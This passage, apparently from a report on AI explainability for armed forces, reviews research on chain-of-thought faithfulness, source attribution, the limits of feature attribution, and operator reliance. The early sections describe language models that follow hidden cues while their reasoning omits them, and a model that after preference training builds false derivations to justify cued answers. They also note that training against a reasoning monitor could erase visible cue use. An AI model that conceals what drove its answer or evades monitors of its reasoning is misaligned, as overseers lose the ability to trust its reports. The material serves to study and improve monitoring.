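| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
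| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor cue resembles the staff's remark about the battery. The two methods give such different results for this cue because one counts any keyword match as an acknowledgement, while the judge looked for reliance on the cue. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases they then argued as if the opinion had not decided their answer. An agent might likewise note in its reasoning that the staff believe the battery has moved, then present its conclusion as though it came from the reports alone.

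The single judge's figures for each model ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its result in the Anthropic study, but Young's cues were more explicit, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. Young also attributed every switch to the cued answer to the cue. Some switches would have happened anyway, and these would distort the first row most, where only 650 of 5,976 answers switched.

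A supplier that hides a model's reasoning and shows officers only a summary is probably removing much of the useful evidence. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had given the cued answer, searching the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the cue. Such words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the cue in any of its 819 final answers. Keywords are a rough measure, since a word like "source" can appear for other reasons.

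*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined individual steps in the reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The model gave the answer suggested by a cue in 95% of cases when the cue was present and in 37% when it was absent. With the cue present, most of the reasoning steps made no appreciable difference to the answer, although the text looked like the working behind it.

### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

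These experiments test whether the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer, which is a demanding standard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that monitoring needs only enough information to catch problems in practice. It suggests treating the reasoning as a scratchpad the model uses for tasks that involve planning or many steps, rather than as an account of how the model thinks.

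A cue such as "the answer is C" takes no working out, so a model can follow it without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues reasoned in 2025 that a cue which takes several steps to decode should leave traces on the scratchpad, and they found this in Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could normally answer. A simple cue put a wrong answer in a tag beside the question, while a complex one gave a rule, such as an arithmetic expression, from which the model had to compute the wrong answer. Their measure was

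$$\Delta = \text{share of cued answers with no mention of the cue} - \text{share of cued answers when there was no cue}$$

With simple cues, $\Delta$ was above zero for every model and reached 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex cues, it fell to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most of the others. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 0.17, but it had received a different kind of complex cue. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex cues, but its reasoning almost always mentioned them.

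This is good evidence that hard computation usually shows up in the text, but weaker evidence that a model cannot hide it, because a model that did not use a complex cue may simply have failed to decode it. What counts as hard also depends on the model. Most needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, while Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points from it, so a result for one model does not carry over to its successor. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models tended to write out their use of a cue even when they could have decoded it without doing so. They suspect this is a habit from training, and warn that it could disappear if developers trained a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning.

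They found signs of such a change in OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After training on example answers, the model often derived the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the cue, and wrote that it was giving way. After the next stage, training on preferences between answers, it followed fewer cues. But when it followed one, it tended to construct a derivation that ended at the cued answer and present this as its own finding. This evidence comes from one family of models and one set of exam questions, but an intelligence summary written this way would look much like the one about the battery.

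The reasoning text is most useful to the brigade for checking the 48-hour estimate, which should involve a distance, a speed and the time needed to set up the launchers. If the text contains no such calculation, the officer has good reason to doubt the number. The text is a poor guide to how much the staff's own remark influenced the answer, because a model can agree with somebody without working anything out. The staff can test that influence better by deleting the remark and asking again.

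### Citations and influence scores

A person can read a cited document to check whether it supports a model's statement, but reading it does not show whether it influenced what the model wrote. A model that writes its own citations may attach a suitable document to a statement it would have made anyway. *AttriBoT* (2024) points out that a list of retrieved documents gives no direct indication of which ones influenced the output.

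The usual test of influence is to remove a source and see what changes. If $C$ is the full set of sources, the influence of source $s$ on a conclusion $y$ is

$$I(s) = \log p(y \mid C) - \log p(y \mid C \setminus s)$$

Removing parts of a text input is like covering part of a photograph, and it has similar weaknesses. Suppose the agent concludes "moved north" with a probability of 0.80. The probability is 0.78 without the report on the trucks, 0.79 without the staff's remark, and 0.20 without either. The individual scores are 0.03 and 0.01, which look negligible, while the score for the pair is 1.39. Either source alone keeps the probability close to 0.80, so removing one at a time doesn't show how much the conclusion depends on having at least one of them.

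A high score would not justify the conclusion either. If the staff had never made their remark, and removing the truck report did change "moved north" to "may have left its base", the report would have influenced the conclusion. But eleven trucks of unknown ownership would still not prove that a battery had moved. *ContextCite* (2024) starts from the expectation that a statement is less reliable when the sources that influenced it do not support it. It found that showing a model the influential sources greatly improved the model's ability to check its own statements. For an officer, too, the sentence to check first is one whose influential source does not support it.

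Seekr, whose agents the defence contractor SNC plans to use, bases its citations on a test of this kind. Its software removes a source, has the model write the answer again, and measures how much the answer changed. It merges duplicate sources so that copies do not split the credit, but two different documents that support the same answer can still split it. A model can also give different answers to the same input, so some of the change may be chance. Seekr's *Context attribution* does not explain how the software allows for this. It warns that the scores do not guarantee a causal relationship in all cases, and that low scores for every source may mean the model relied on what it had learned in training.

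### Training data and agent logs

In that case, the officer's question is about the training data. Strictly defined, a training example's influence is the difference between the model's output and the output of a model trained without that example. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every example, so software has to estimate the difference or measure something easier. For instance, *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, ranks documents by how well they support a response, but a document can support a response without having influenced it.

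Seekr's version covers fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a customer's needs, and returns question-and-answer pairs from that training. Seekr says an internal language model rates each pair's influence as high, medium or low. The rating is therefore a second model's estimate, and a developer would have to retrain the first model without the pairs to confirm it. If the army had fine-tuned its agent on exercises in which missing launchers always meant a move, the tool might well find those exercises, which would be a valuable lead.

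The search would miss a habit that came from the model's original training. According to Seekr's *Training data attribution*, the tool is also unavailable for models fine-tuned on preferences or by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs. OLMo-3 began to build justifications for cued answers during preference training, so the tool could not trace that fault in a model that a customer had trained the same way.

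The agent log is the most dependable of the five records because ordinary software writes it, not the model. Seekr's logs cover every call to the model and every use of a tool, with inputs, results and times. For the battery, the log might show that the agent also retrieved a maintenance schedule, omitted from the summary, that listed four launchers for overhaul that week. This would do more to discredit the assessment than any written reason. But the log could not show whether the staff's remark, the agent's training or the length of the file led it to discount the schedule. *Explainability You Can Defend*, by Seekr's technology chief and a colleague (Poulis and Bauer), argues that neither logs nor generated explanations are enough, and that a defensible account needs evidence of what influenced the output.

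### Seekr's patented technology

When SNC (2026) announced the partnership, it described "Seekr's patented explainability technology" as important to trusted systems. Seekr's *Virtual Patent Marking* lists one patent with a title about explanation, US 12,511,557, on "explaining and contesting outcomes of generative AI models". Seekr's chief executive is one of the patent's inventors, and Patent Leaderboard's page on him, *Patrick C. Condo*, gives the grant date as 30 December 2025.

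*Your AI Will Be Challenged in Court* (Seekr, 2026) divides explanation into context attribution, data attribution and model attribution, the last of which would show how the model's internal structure produced an output. Seekr says its patents include an "aggregator architecture" behind this, and that customers need a way to reconcile the three when they conflict. In August, Seekr (2026) again presented all three as parts of one system. But *Explainability*, the overview in Seekr's technical documentation, describes only the first two, along with a function that finds the file, page and lines a passage came from. It lists no tool for model attribution or for reconciling conflicting results.

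Seekr's public documents show that its product tests the influence of sources and rates fine-tuning examples, but they don't show what the aggregator does, whether customers can use model attribution, or which of these functions SNC means by "patented". The patent's claims legally define the invention, but a company does not have to build everything it patents.

SNC's first planned use is to propose courses of action and rank threats for aircrews. In Seekr's ordinary chat interface, users have to click to start a source trace and then wait 5 to 15 seconds, according to Seekr's *Understand a response*. Unless the cockpit version is much faster, a crew under threat will have to act on a recommendation before seeing which sources shaped it.

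## How much an explanation reveals about the model

People who read an explanation of one output usually want to know something about other outputs. The mechanic who sees that vibration added 0.45 to an engine's risk of failure expects the risk to fall once she fixes the vibration. An officer who sees a heat map over a mine's shadow expects the classifier to respond to shadows elsewhere. Researchers have examined such expectations by comparing explanation methods and by proving what an explanation can and cannot rule out.

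### Measured disagreement

If six methods gave the same reasons for a score, the mechanic could put some trust in those reasons. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) measured how often popular methods conflict. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to models for four data sets: a table of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, a table of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty, a set of news articles and a set of photographs.

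The definitions of disagreement came from interviews with data scientists. Suppose one method lists the main reasons for a model's prediction about an engine as vibration, operating hours and oil temperature, and another lists them as vibration, oil temperature and operating hours. Both lists contain the same three features, so their feature agreement is 1. Only vibration has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 1/3. Other measures compare the signs of the features' contributions, or compute a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

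For the neural network that classified defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of explanation methods had a negative rank correlation on more than one defendant. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan applicants, who had more features, and at least as much on neural networks as on simpler logistic regression models. On the news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words.

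On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when each feature was a whole region of the picture. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that worked pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001. Some of the agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP is unsurprising, because both hide regions and fit a weighted sum to the results.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of them from industry, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose the KernelSHAP method 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input 7.0% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Of 19 participants who answered a question about their own work, 14 had encountered such conflicts there. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb,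 five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

The numbers are small, but choosing heat maps by intuition is worrying, because when a classifier is faulty, the accurate heat map may be the one that looks odd.

Measuring faithfulness is a better idea but has its own difficulties. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, a 2019 benchmark called ROAR found that many popular methods estimated feature importance no better than random, and that their ranking varied by data set. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared measures of faithfulness for tabular classifiers because users had many to choose from and no clear way to proceed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. That would spare the mechanic a confusing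 choice, but two explanations can agree and both be wrong about the model.

### Different questions and different models

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods often compute different quantities, so asking which one is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions the user prefers. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in vibration, while SHAP compares the engine with a baseline, so their results can differ just as a car's current speed can differ from its average speed over a journey. The mechanic sees one bar chart and may not know which quantity it shows.

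An explanation can also depend on how engineers prepare the data. In earlier work, sorting ages into bands changed SHAP's importance scores even when the trained classifier stayed the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) builds on that work by measuring this effect and each explainer's random noise on the same census records, so that a change caused by the age bands is not mistaken for noise.

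The same method can also produce different explanations when only the model differs. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP rankings from pairs of models that gave the same predictions, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of them. Rankings agreed closely between models of the same type, but often not between tree-based and linear models. A linear model cannot represent a joint effect, such as a risk that rises sharply only when vibration and hours are both high, so it has to spread that effect over individual features.

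Both explanations in such a pair may be accurate, since the models agree on a yes-or-no label but may reach it by different calculations and with different scores. Another model with the same predictions could have produced a different SHAP ranking, so the result is a reason not to treat a ranking as a fact about the engine, though it does not prove that SHAP fails.

Retraining can have the same effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the most important feature changed in 68% of 77 public data sets, and proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two sensors on one shaft give almost the same reading. One training run may produce a model that relies on the left sensor, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on the right one. A ranking must then either change between runs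 or be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the order of the two sensors undecided. An air force that retrained its model every week could get a different main reason each time for the same engine.

### What an explanation rules out

These experiments do not settle how much the mechanic can learn from a single explanation that the software has computed correctly. Günther and colleagues turned that question into mathematics. For the engine with a risk of 0.90, their test runs as follows:

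1. Start with every model the mechanic considers possible, for instance all decision trees.
2. Keep the models that give this engine a risk of 0.90.
3. From those, keep the models that would also receive the same explanation, 0.45 for vibration and 0.35 for hours.
4. Draw a random sample of other engines, and list every pattern of scores that the models from step 2 could give them. Do the same for the models from step 3.

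The explanation is informative if the second list can be shorter than the first. If the lists are always the same, the explanation has ruled out nothing about the other engines that the score had not already ruled out. In symbols, with $f$ for the real model, $x_0$ for the engine, $\mathcal{E}$ for the explanation method and $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of possible models,

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

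and the explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample $S$,

$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

where $|_S$ means the patterns of predictions a set of models can produce on the sample. An earlier version of the paper compared how well the two sets could fit random labels. The revision of November 2026 compares the patterns directly, which makes the negative results stronger.

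An explanation can be faithful to the model without being informative. One that only repeats the score of 0.90 is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't rule out any account of how the model reached that score.

Gradients are the simplest example of an explanation that can fail the test. Let $x$ be a vibration reading on a scale from 0 to 1, and add a ripple, $0.001\sin(1000(x - x_0))$, to a smooth model. The ripple leaves the score at $x_0$ unchanged and moves every other score by at most 0.001, but it raises the slope at $x_0$ by 1, so a slope of −0.5 becomes +0.5. Unless the mechanic can rule out such ripples, she can't learn anything about the model at other points from its slope at one point.

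Limiting the curvature excludes them. If the slope itself can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of $x$, then

$$\big|f(x) - f(x_0) - f'(x_0)(x - x_0)\big| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}(x - x_0)^2$$

With a slope of 1 and $\beta = 2$, increasing the reading by 0.1 must raise the score by 0.09 to 0.11. The ripple has a curvature of up to 1,000, and with $\beta = 1000$ the same formula allows an error of 5, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1. Limiting the slope alone is not enough, because a function with gentle slopes can still change direction abruptly.

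Günther and colleagues proved corresponding results for three other kinds of explanation. One is the anchor, a rule such as "vibration above 0.7 and more than 2,000 hours" that is given with its precision. Precision is the share of engines fitting the rule that get the same label as the engine being explained.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
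| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | No case among those studied | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that need not be the nearest | A tree of any depth or any differentiable function | A tree of limited depth, or a function of limited slope if the software also gives the counterfactual's score |
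| Nearest counterfactual | No case among those studied | A tree of any depth or any differentiable function |

An engine's SHAP values depend on the model's average score and on its scores for rows that share at least one exact value with that engine, such as the same vibration reading. A deep tree can isolate each of fifty other engines in its own tiny leaf and give it any score, without changing the scores of the rows that determine the SHAP values. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so a tree of depth three has at most eight. Once the other engines' scores have used up all eight, the tree can't also be made to produce arbitrary SHAP values.

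Even when a model is simple, SHAP may reveal little about it if the model's features move together. In one example, two features always have equal values, as thrust and fuel flow nearly do in an engine. SHAP also runs the model on unequal pairs, which never occur in practice. Changing the model's scores for those pairs could produce almost any SHAP values without changing the score of any real engine. SHAP was uninformative in this case even for models that divide the data into a fixed grid.

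The nearest counterfactual reveals more, because every engine closer than it must have the same label as the engine being explained. But commonly used search programs stop at a reasonably close counterfactual and cannot guarantee that it is the nearest. The mechanic then learns only the label of one more engine.

A limit on the slope can fix this. Suppose the supplier can show that the risk never changes by more than 0.5 per unit of distance. If the squadron's limit is a risk of 0.25 and the software reports a counterfactual with a risk of 0.20, every engine within a distance of 0.1 from that counterfactual also passes. The mechanic needs the counterfactual's score to draw this conclusion.

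Günther and colleagues proved that wherever one explanation is marked uninformative in the table, any finite number of them is also uninformative, provided that anchors do not overlap. Each explanation constrains the model only in a very small region, so a flexible model can be consistent with all the explanations and still behave in any way on the rest of the sample. The theorems assume that the supplier is honest and that the explanations are computed exactly. They cover only tabular data, so they apply to maintenance software but not directly to sonar heat maps or written reasons.

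### From an attribution to a repair

The mechanic may ask more narrowly whether lowering the vibration would lower the risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied this kind of inference in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

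An example with one feature, vibration, shows the difficulty. Half the fleet has a reading of 3, half has a reading of 11, and the engine in question has a reading of 7.

| Vibration | Risk in model C | Risk in model D |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 7 (this engine) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The average risk in the fleet is 0.50 under both models, so completeness requires that vibration's contribution be 0.40 in both. Yet lowering the vibration lowers the risk under model C and raises it under model D. The positive contribution shows only that this engine's risk is above the fleet's average.

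The theorem generalises this. Let the mechanic use any rule she likes for inferring from the attribution whether the risk rises or falls with vibration near the current reading. Let Spec be the lowest probability of a correct verdict among all models whose risk rises, and Sens the lowest among all models whose risk falls. Then

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves the same total. The proof assumes that the baseline contains readings outside the neighbourhood, and that the model could be any of a large family of functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Under these assumptions, a model can combine any behaviour near the engine's readings with any attribution, because changing the model far from those readings can alter the attribution without affecting its behaviour near them.

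A model can depend on a feature even when an explanation gives that feature a contribution of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated benefit to patients. The model could have depended strongly on those criteria, with effects that cancelled out in the average.

Such results describe the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with a random value of $a$, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and tested how well attributions could identify the direction in which the output changed with a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients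 were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular data sets, but no method did well on the three image sets.

The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about software that hides whole regions of an image. The tabular tests are closer to the mechanic's problem, but they used small neural networks, while much maintenance software uses decision trees.

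### How far the theorems apply to trained models

The mechanic's knowledge of engines does not rule out model D, because the model may have learned something other than how engines behave. If the squadron had grounded all its worst engines before recording their failures, the training data could show that engines with very high vibration seldom fail in flight. Engineers do make a model like D less likely when they choose the type of model, limit its size and train it on data from real engines, and few would field a model whose predicted risk falls as vibration rises.

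*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) concludes that LIME and SHAP usually identify the most important features correctly. It compares groups of models that predict about equally well and checks whether differences in their explanations match differences in how they respond when a feature changes. LIME and SHAP each failed this check in about 14% of the pairs to which it applied. Bilodeau and colleagues ran a harder test, which covered every numerical feature, including unimportant ones, and the effect of small changes. An attribution may therefore identify the most important features fairly well but still be a poor guide to what a particular adjustment will do.

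A supplier could also provide the missing knowledge by proving a limit on the model's depth or slope, but this is of limited help. Every tree in use has a finite depth, so it is easy to qualify as "informative", but the proof for SHAP needs a sample about as large as the number of compartments, and a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million. A model that adds up 500 trees of depth six can be equivalent to one tree of depth 3,000. Günther and colleagues leave open how much information an explanation carries in such cases. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, argue that SHAP can mislead even when the model's output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also holds for such models.

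The framework is also too strict because it considers only whether an outcome is possible, not how probable it is. Take an anchor with a precision of 99% and fifty random engines that fit its rule. For any fixed model with that anchor, the chance that all fifty get the opposite label is $0.01^{50}$. The anchor still counts as uninformative under the framework, since some tree with the same anchor could produce that pattern on those fifty engines. A statistician would call it very informative, and Günther and colleagues name reasoning from high probability as a direction for further work. This objection is a weaker defence of SHAP. An anchor covers a band of readings, while SHAP values depend on rows with exactly the same vibration or exactly the same hours as this engine, and in continuous data almost no other engine has them.

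An attribution can also be correct when the guarantee fails. If a model adds up separate functions of vibration and hours, SHAP recovers exactly what each function contributes to this engine's score. That attribution is still uninformative in the theorem's sense when the functions can be arbitrarily complicated, because the contribution at one reading does not determine the contribution at the next. The theorems therefore do not show that the mechanic's bar chart is wrong, only that she needs something besides the chart before she can rely on it for another engine or for the same engine after a repair.

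### Explanations as leads

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that post-hoc explanations are imperfect but defends them as a source of hypotheses for scientists to test. Testers can treat a suspicious feature the same way, as researchers did when they found leaked answers in medical records. However, Oh assumes that researchers can access the model, and excludes proprietary systems and models that generate text. Much of the software sold to armed forces is proprietary or generates text.

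Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly predictive model and a perfectly faithful explanation of it would not show that the world works as the model does. For example, if a model predicts engine failures from vibration, but a crack causes both, a mechanic has to inspect the engine to find the crack. A better explanation of the model could not replace that inspection.

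An explanation supports some conclusions without further testing. An attribution with a stated baseline correctly compares an engine's score with the baseline's average, and a counterfactual proven to be the nearest shows that every closer input gets the same label as the original. But the model may still use a feature whose contribution is zero, and a complicated model may still be biased even if a thousand attributions show no suspicious feature. An investigator who has only the explanation of a disputed output cannot infer how the model would have treated a slightly different case.

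Instead of relying on an explanation, an investigator can run the model on the disputed case. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then querying the model until the answers settle it. Suppose the model's score cannot change faster than the input, and the question is whether a 5% change in one feature can move the score by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs at random values would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time. For ten features changing together, the same detection rate takes about 20,000 runs. That is practical for a small maintenance model on an ordinary computer, but the investigator needs the exact version of the model that produced the disputed output and permission to run it.

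## What explanations do to operators' decisions

An operator has a label, a score, perhaps an explanation, and sometimes less than a minute to decide, whereas an investigator can query a model thousands of times before reaching a conclusion. Researchers test whether the explanation helps by giving some people an AI system's advice with an explanation and others the advice alone, then comparing their decisions.

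Whether explanations help operators depends on what researchers measure. They may measure whether people like the explained system more, follow its advice more often (reliance), follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong (appropriate reliance), or make more correct decisions. A supplier can truthfully report a gain in liking or reliance even when operators are catching fewer of the system's mistakes.

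Suppose a classifier labels 100 sonar contacts as mines or rocks and gets 80 right. An operator sees each label and makes the final choice. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy, $r_c$ the share of its correct labels that the operator accepts, and $r_w$ the share of its wrong labels that the operator accepts. Then

$$\text{labels accepted} = a\,r_c + (1-a)\,r_w, \qquad \text{correct decisions} = a\,r_c + (1-a)(1-r_w)$$

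The table compares three invented displays. The last column assumes that the drone moves to an unfamiliar seabed, where the classifier gets only 50 labels right, and that the operator's habits stay the same.

| Display | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | All labels accepted | Correct decisions | Correct decisions on the new seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 85% | 50% | 78% | 78% | 68% |
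| Label with a persuasive explanation | 95% | 85% | 93% | 79% | 55% |
| Label with a revealing explanation | 90% | 30% | 78% | 86% | 80% |

The persuasive explanation raises reliance sharply and accuracy a little, so a trial on the familiar seabed would look like a success. But the operator catches only three of the classifier's twenty mistakes, down from ten, and does worse on the new seabed than with no explanation. The revealing explanation does not change reliance, so a trial that measured only how often operators followed the system would miss its benefit.

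Operators show automation bias when they accept wrong labels that they should have checked. They show algorithm aversion when they reject a machine's advice more readily than the same advice from a person. Algorithm aversion is harder to detect, because an operator who rejects a correct label may trust their own eyes more and would have overruled a colleague too.

### DARPA's user studies

About 12,700 people took part in DARPA's user studies. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. The studies are therefore better evidence about the general public than about trained operators, who know the job and may be held responsible for the result.

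Turek summarised the findings in 2021. Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. This supports a supplier's claim that customers like explanations, but people can like an explanation that misleads them. Explanations could improve performance only if the task was difficult enough for the help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make it worse.

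The findings on difficulty and effort imply that explanations are useful in a fairly narrow range of cases. If an operator can see at a glance that a contact is a rock, a heat map adds nothing. If the contact is ambiguous and a ship is approaching, the heat map may help, but it takes attention the operator can hardly spare. It probably helps more when an analyst reviews the same image the next morning, because the task is still hard and the analyst has enough time.

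Turek also reported that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases. This is the most encouraging result for armed forces, since those are the cases where an operator needs to intervene. But the slides give no effect sizes, and the only source they cite for the user-study findings is an evaluation report from May 2019, two years before the programme ended. They also don't define "helpful". An explanation might lead people to reject a wrong output, or only help them understand the mistake once they know about it.

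A project by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare developed software to detect collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. The software explained each diagnosis by showing similar cases from its training data. Radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. The radiologists apparently learned something about the algorithm from the explanations, but a doctor who can predict its answer still has to work out whether that answer is right.

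Carnegie Mellon researchers gave people an interactive tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which someone has tampered with so that a hidden trigger in an image produces a wrong label. People using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. They could test a suspected trigger on the classifier, which an operator at sea usually cannot do.

Researchers at Berkeley let users advise a self-driving system through written rules. This increased trust significantly more than explanations alone, and Turek reports that it also made the driving safer. Users may value being able to correct a system more than being told why it made a mistake.

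DARPA had planned to test the teams' methods on the same problems but decided that a range of problems would be more valuable, which made the results hard to compare. To keep standards up, evaluators at the Naval Research Laboratory scored the design of each study, including its tasks, participants, hypotheses and analysis. A high score meant that the study tested an explanation fairly, whatever the result.

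By the end of the programme, its managers regarded user studies as the best way to judge explanations and thought researchers would often need several kinds of measure at once. They also said the field still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works. Turek adds that measurements can change over time, so an operator's behaviour in a one-hour session may be a poor guide to their behaviour after six months with the system.

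### Civilian experiments on reliance

Later experiments have come closer to measuring whether people follow good AI advice and reject bad advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured this objectively, selected from 729 search results from 2018 onwards. They excluded studies that had counted only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind.

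The studies tried various ways of improving appropriate reliance, including explanations. Seven found a benefit, five found harm and six found no explicit effect. These counts cover all the methods, not just explanations, and weight small and large experiments equally, so they cannot give an average effect. Still, a feature meant to improve decisions can evidently make them worse, and a buyer should expect a supplier to have tested for that.

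Raees and Papangelis also warn against using trust as a substitute for reliance. A person may greatly trust a system because it tends to agree with them, without assessing its advice. Another may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, as is common in armed forces.

Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven simulated the AI. In most of the studies, participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer, which let researchers see when the advice changed it. Operators often see the machine's label as soon as they look at the screen. They may be more easily led than the participants were, because they don't commit to an answer of their own first.

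*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) draws on two reviews. One concluded that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes people engage critically with the advice and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The other review found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the sonar example, a better classifier would raise $a$ but could also raise $r_w$, because an operator who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to examine the next one.

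### Advice without explanations at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in which 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. The cadets had a guide to three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to answer.

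Cadets gave a first answer, then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and cadets read that this adviser either had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in testing. The experiment tests the effects of who gives advice and how confident the advice sounds. Because neither adviser gave reasons, it cannot show how explanations affect decisions.

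Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time on the algorithm's advice and 6.1% on the analyst's, a difference that was not statistically significant. They showed no algorithm aversion in the sense of following a machine's advice less often than a person's. The statement about testing had a larger effect. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not.

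Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets adjust their trust to the evidence, which would be sensible outside the laboratory. But the researchers made advice right or wrong at random, so the "well tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other one. One sentence about testing nearly doubled the rate at which cadets changed their minds, and a supplier's unsupported claim might have the same effect.

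Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education. The figures below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
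| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to the algorithm's correct answer, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the algorithm into a mistake. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may be the reason, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public's practice score of 52% was also barely better than guessing between two answers, so many of them may have had no firm opinion to defend. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. However, the two groups took the test three years apart, and people were not randomly assigned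 to attend West Point.

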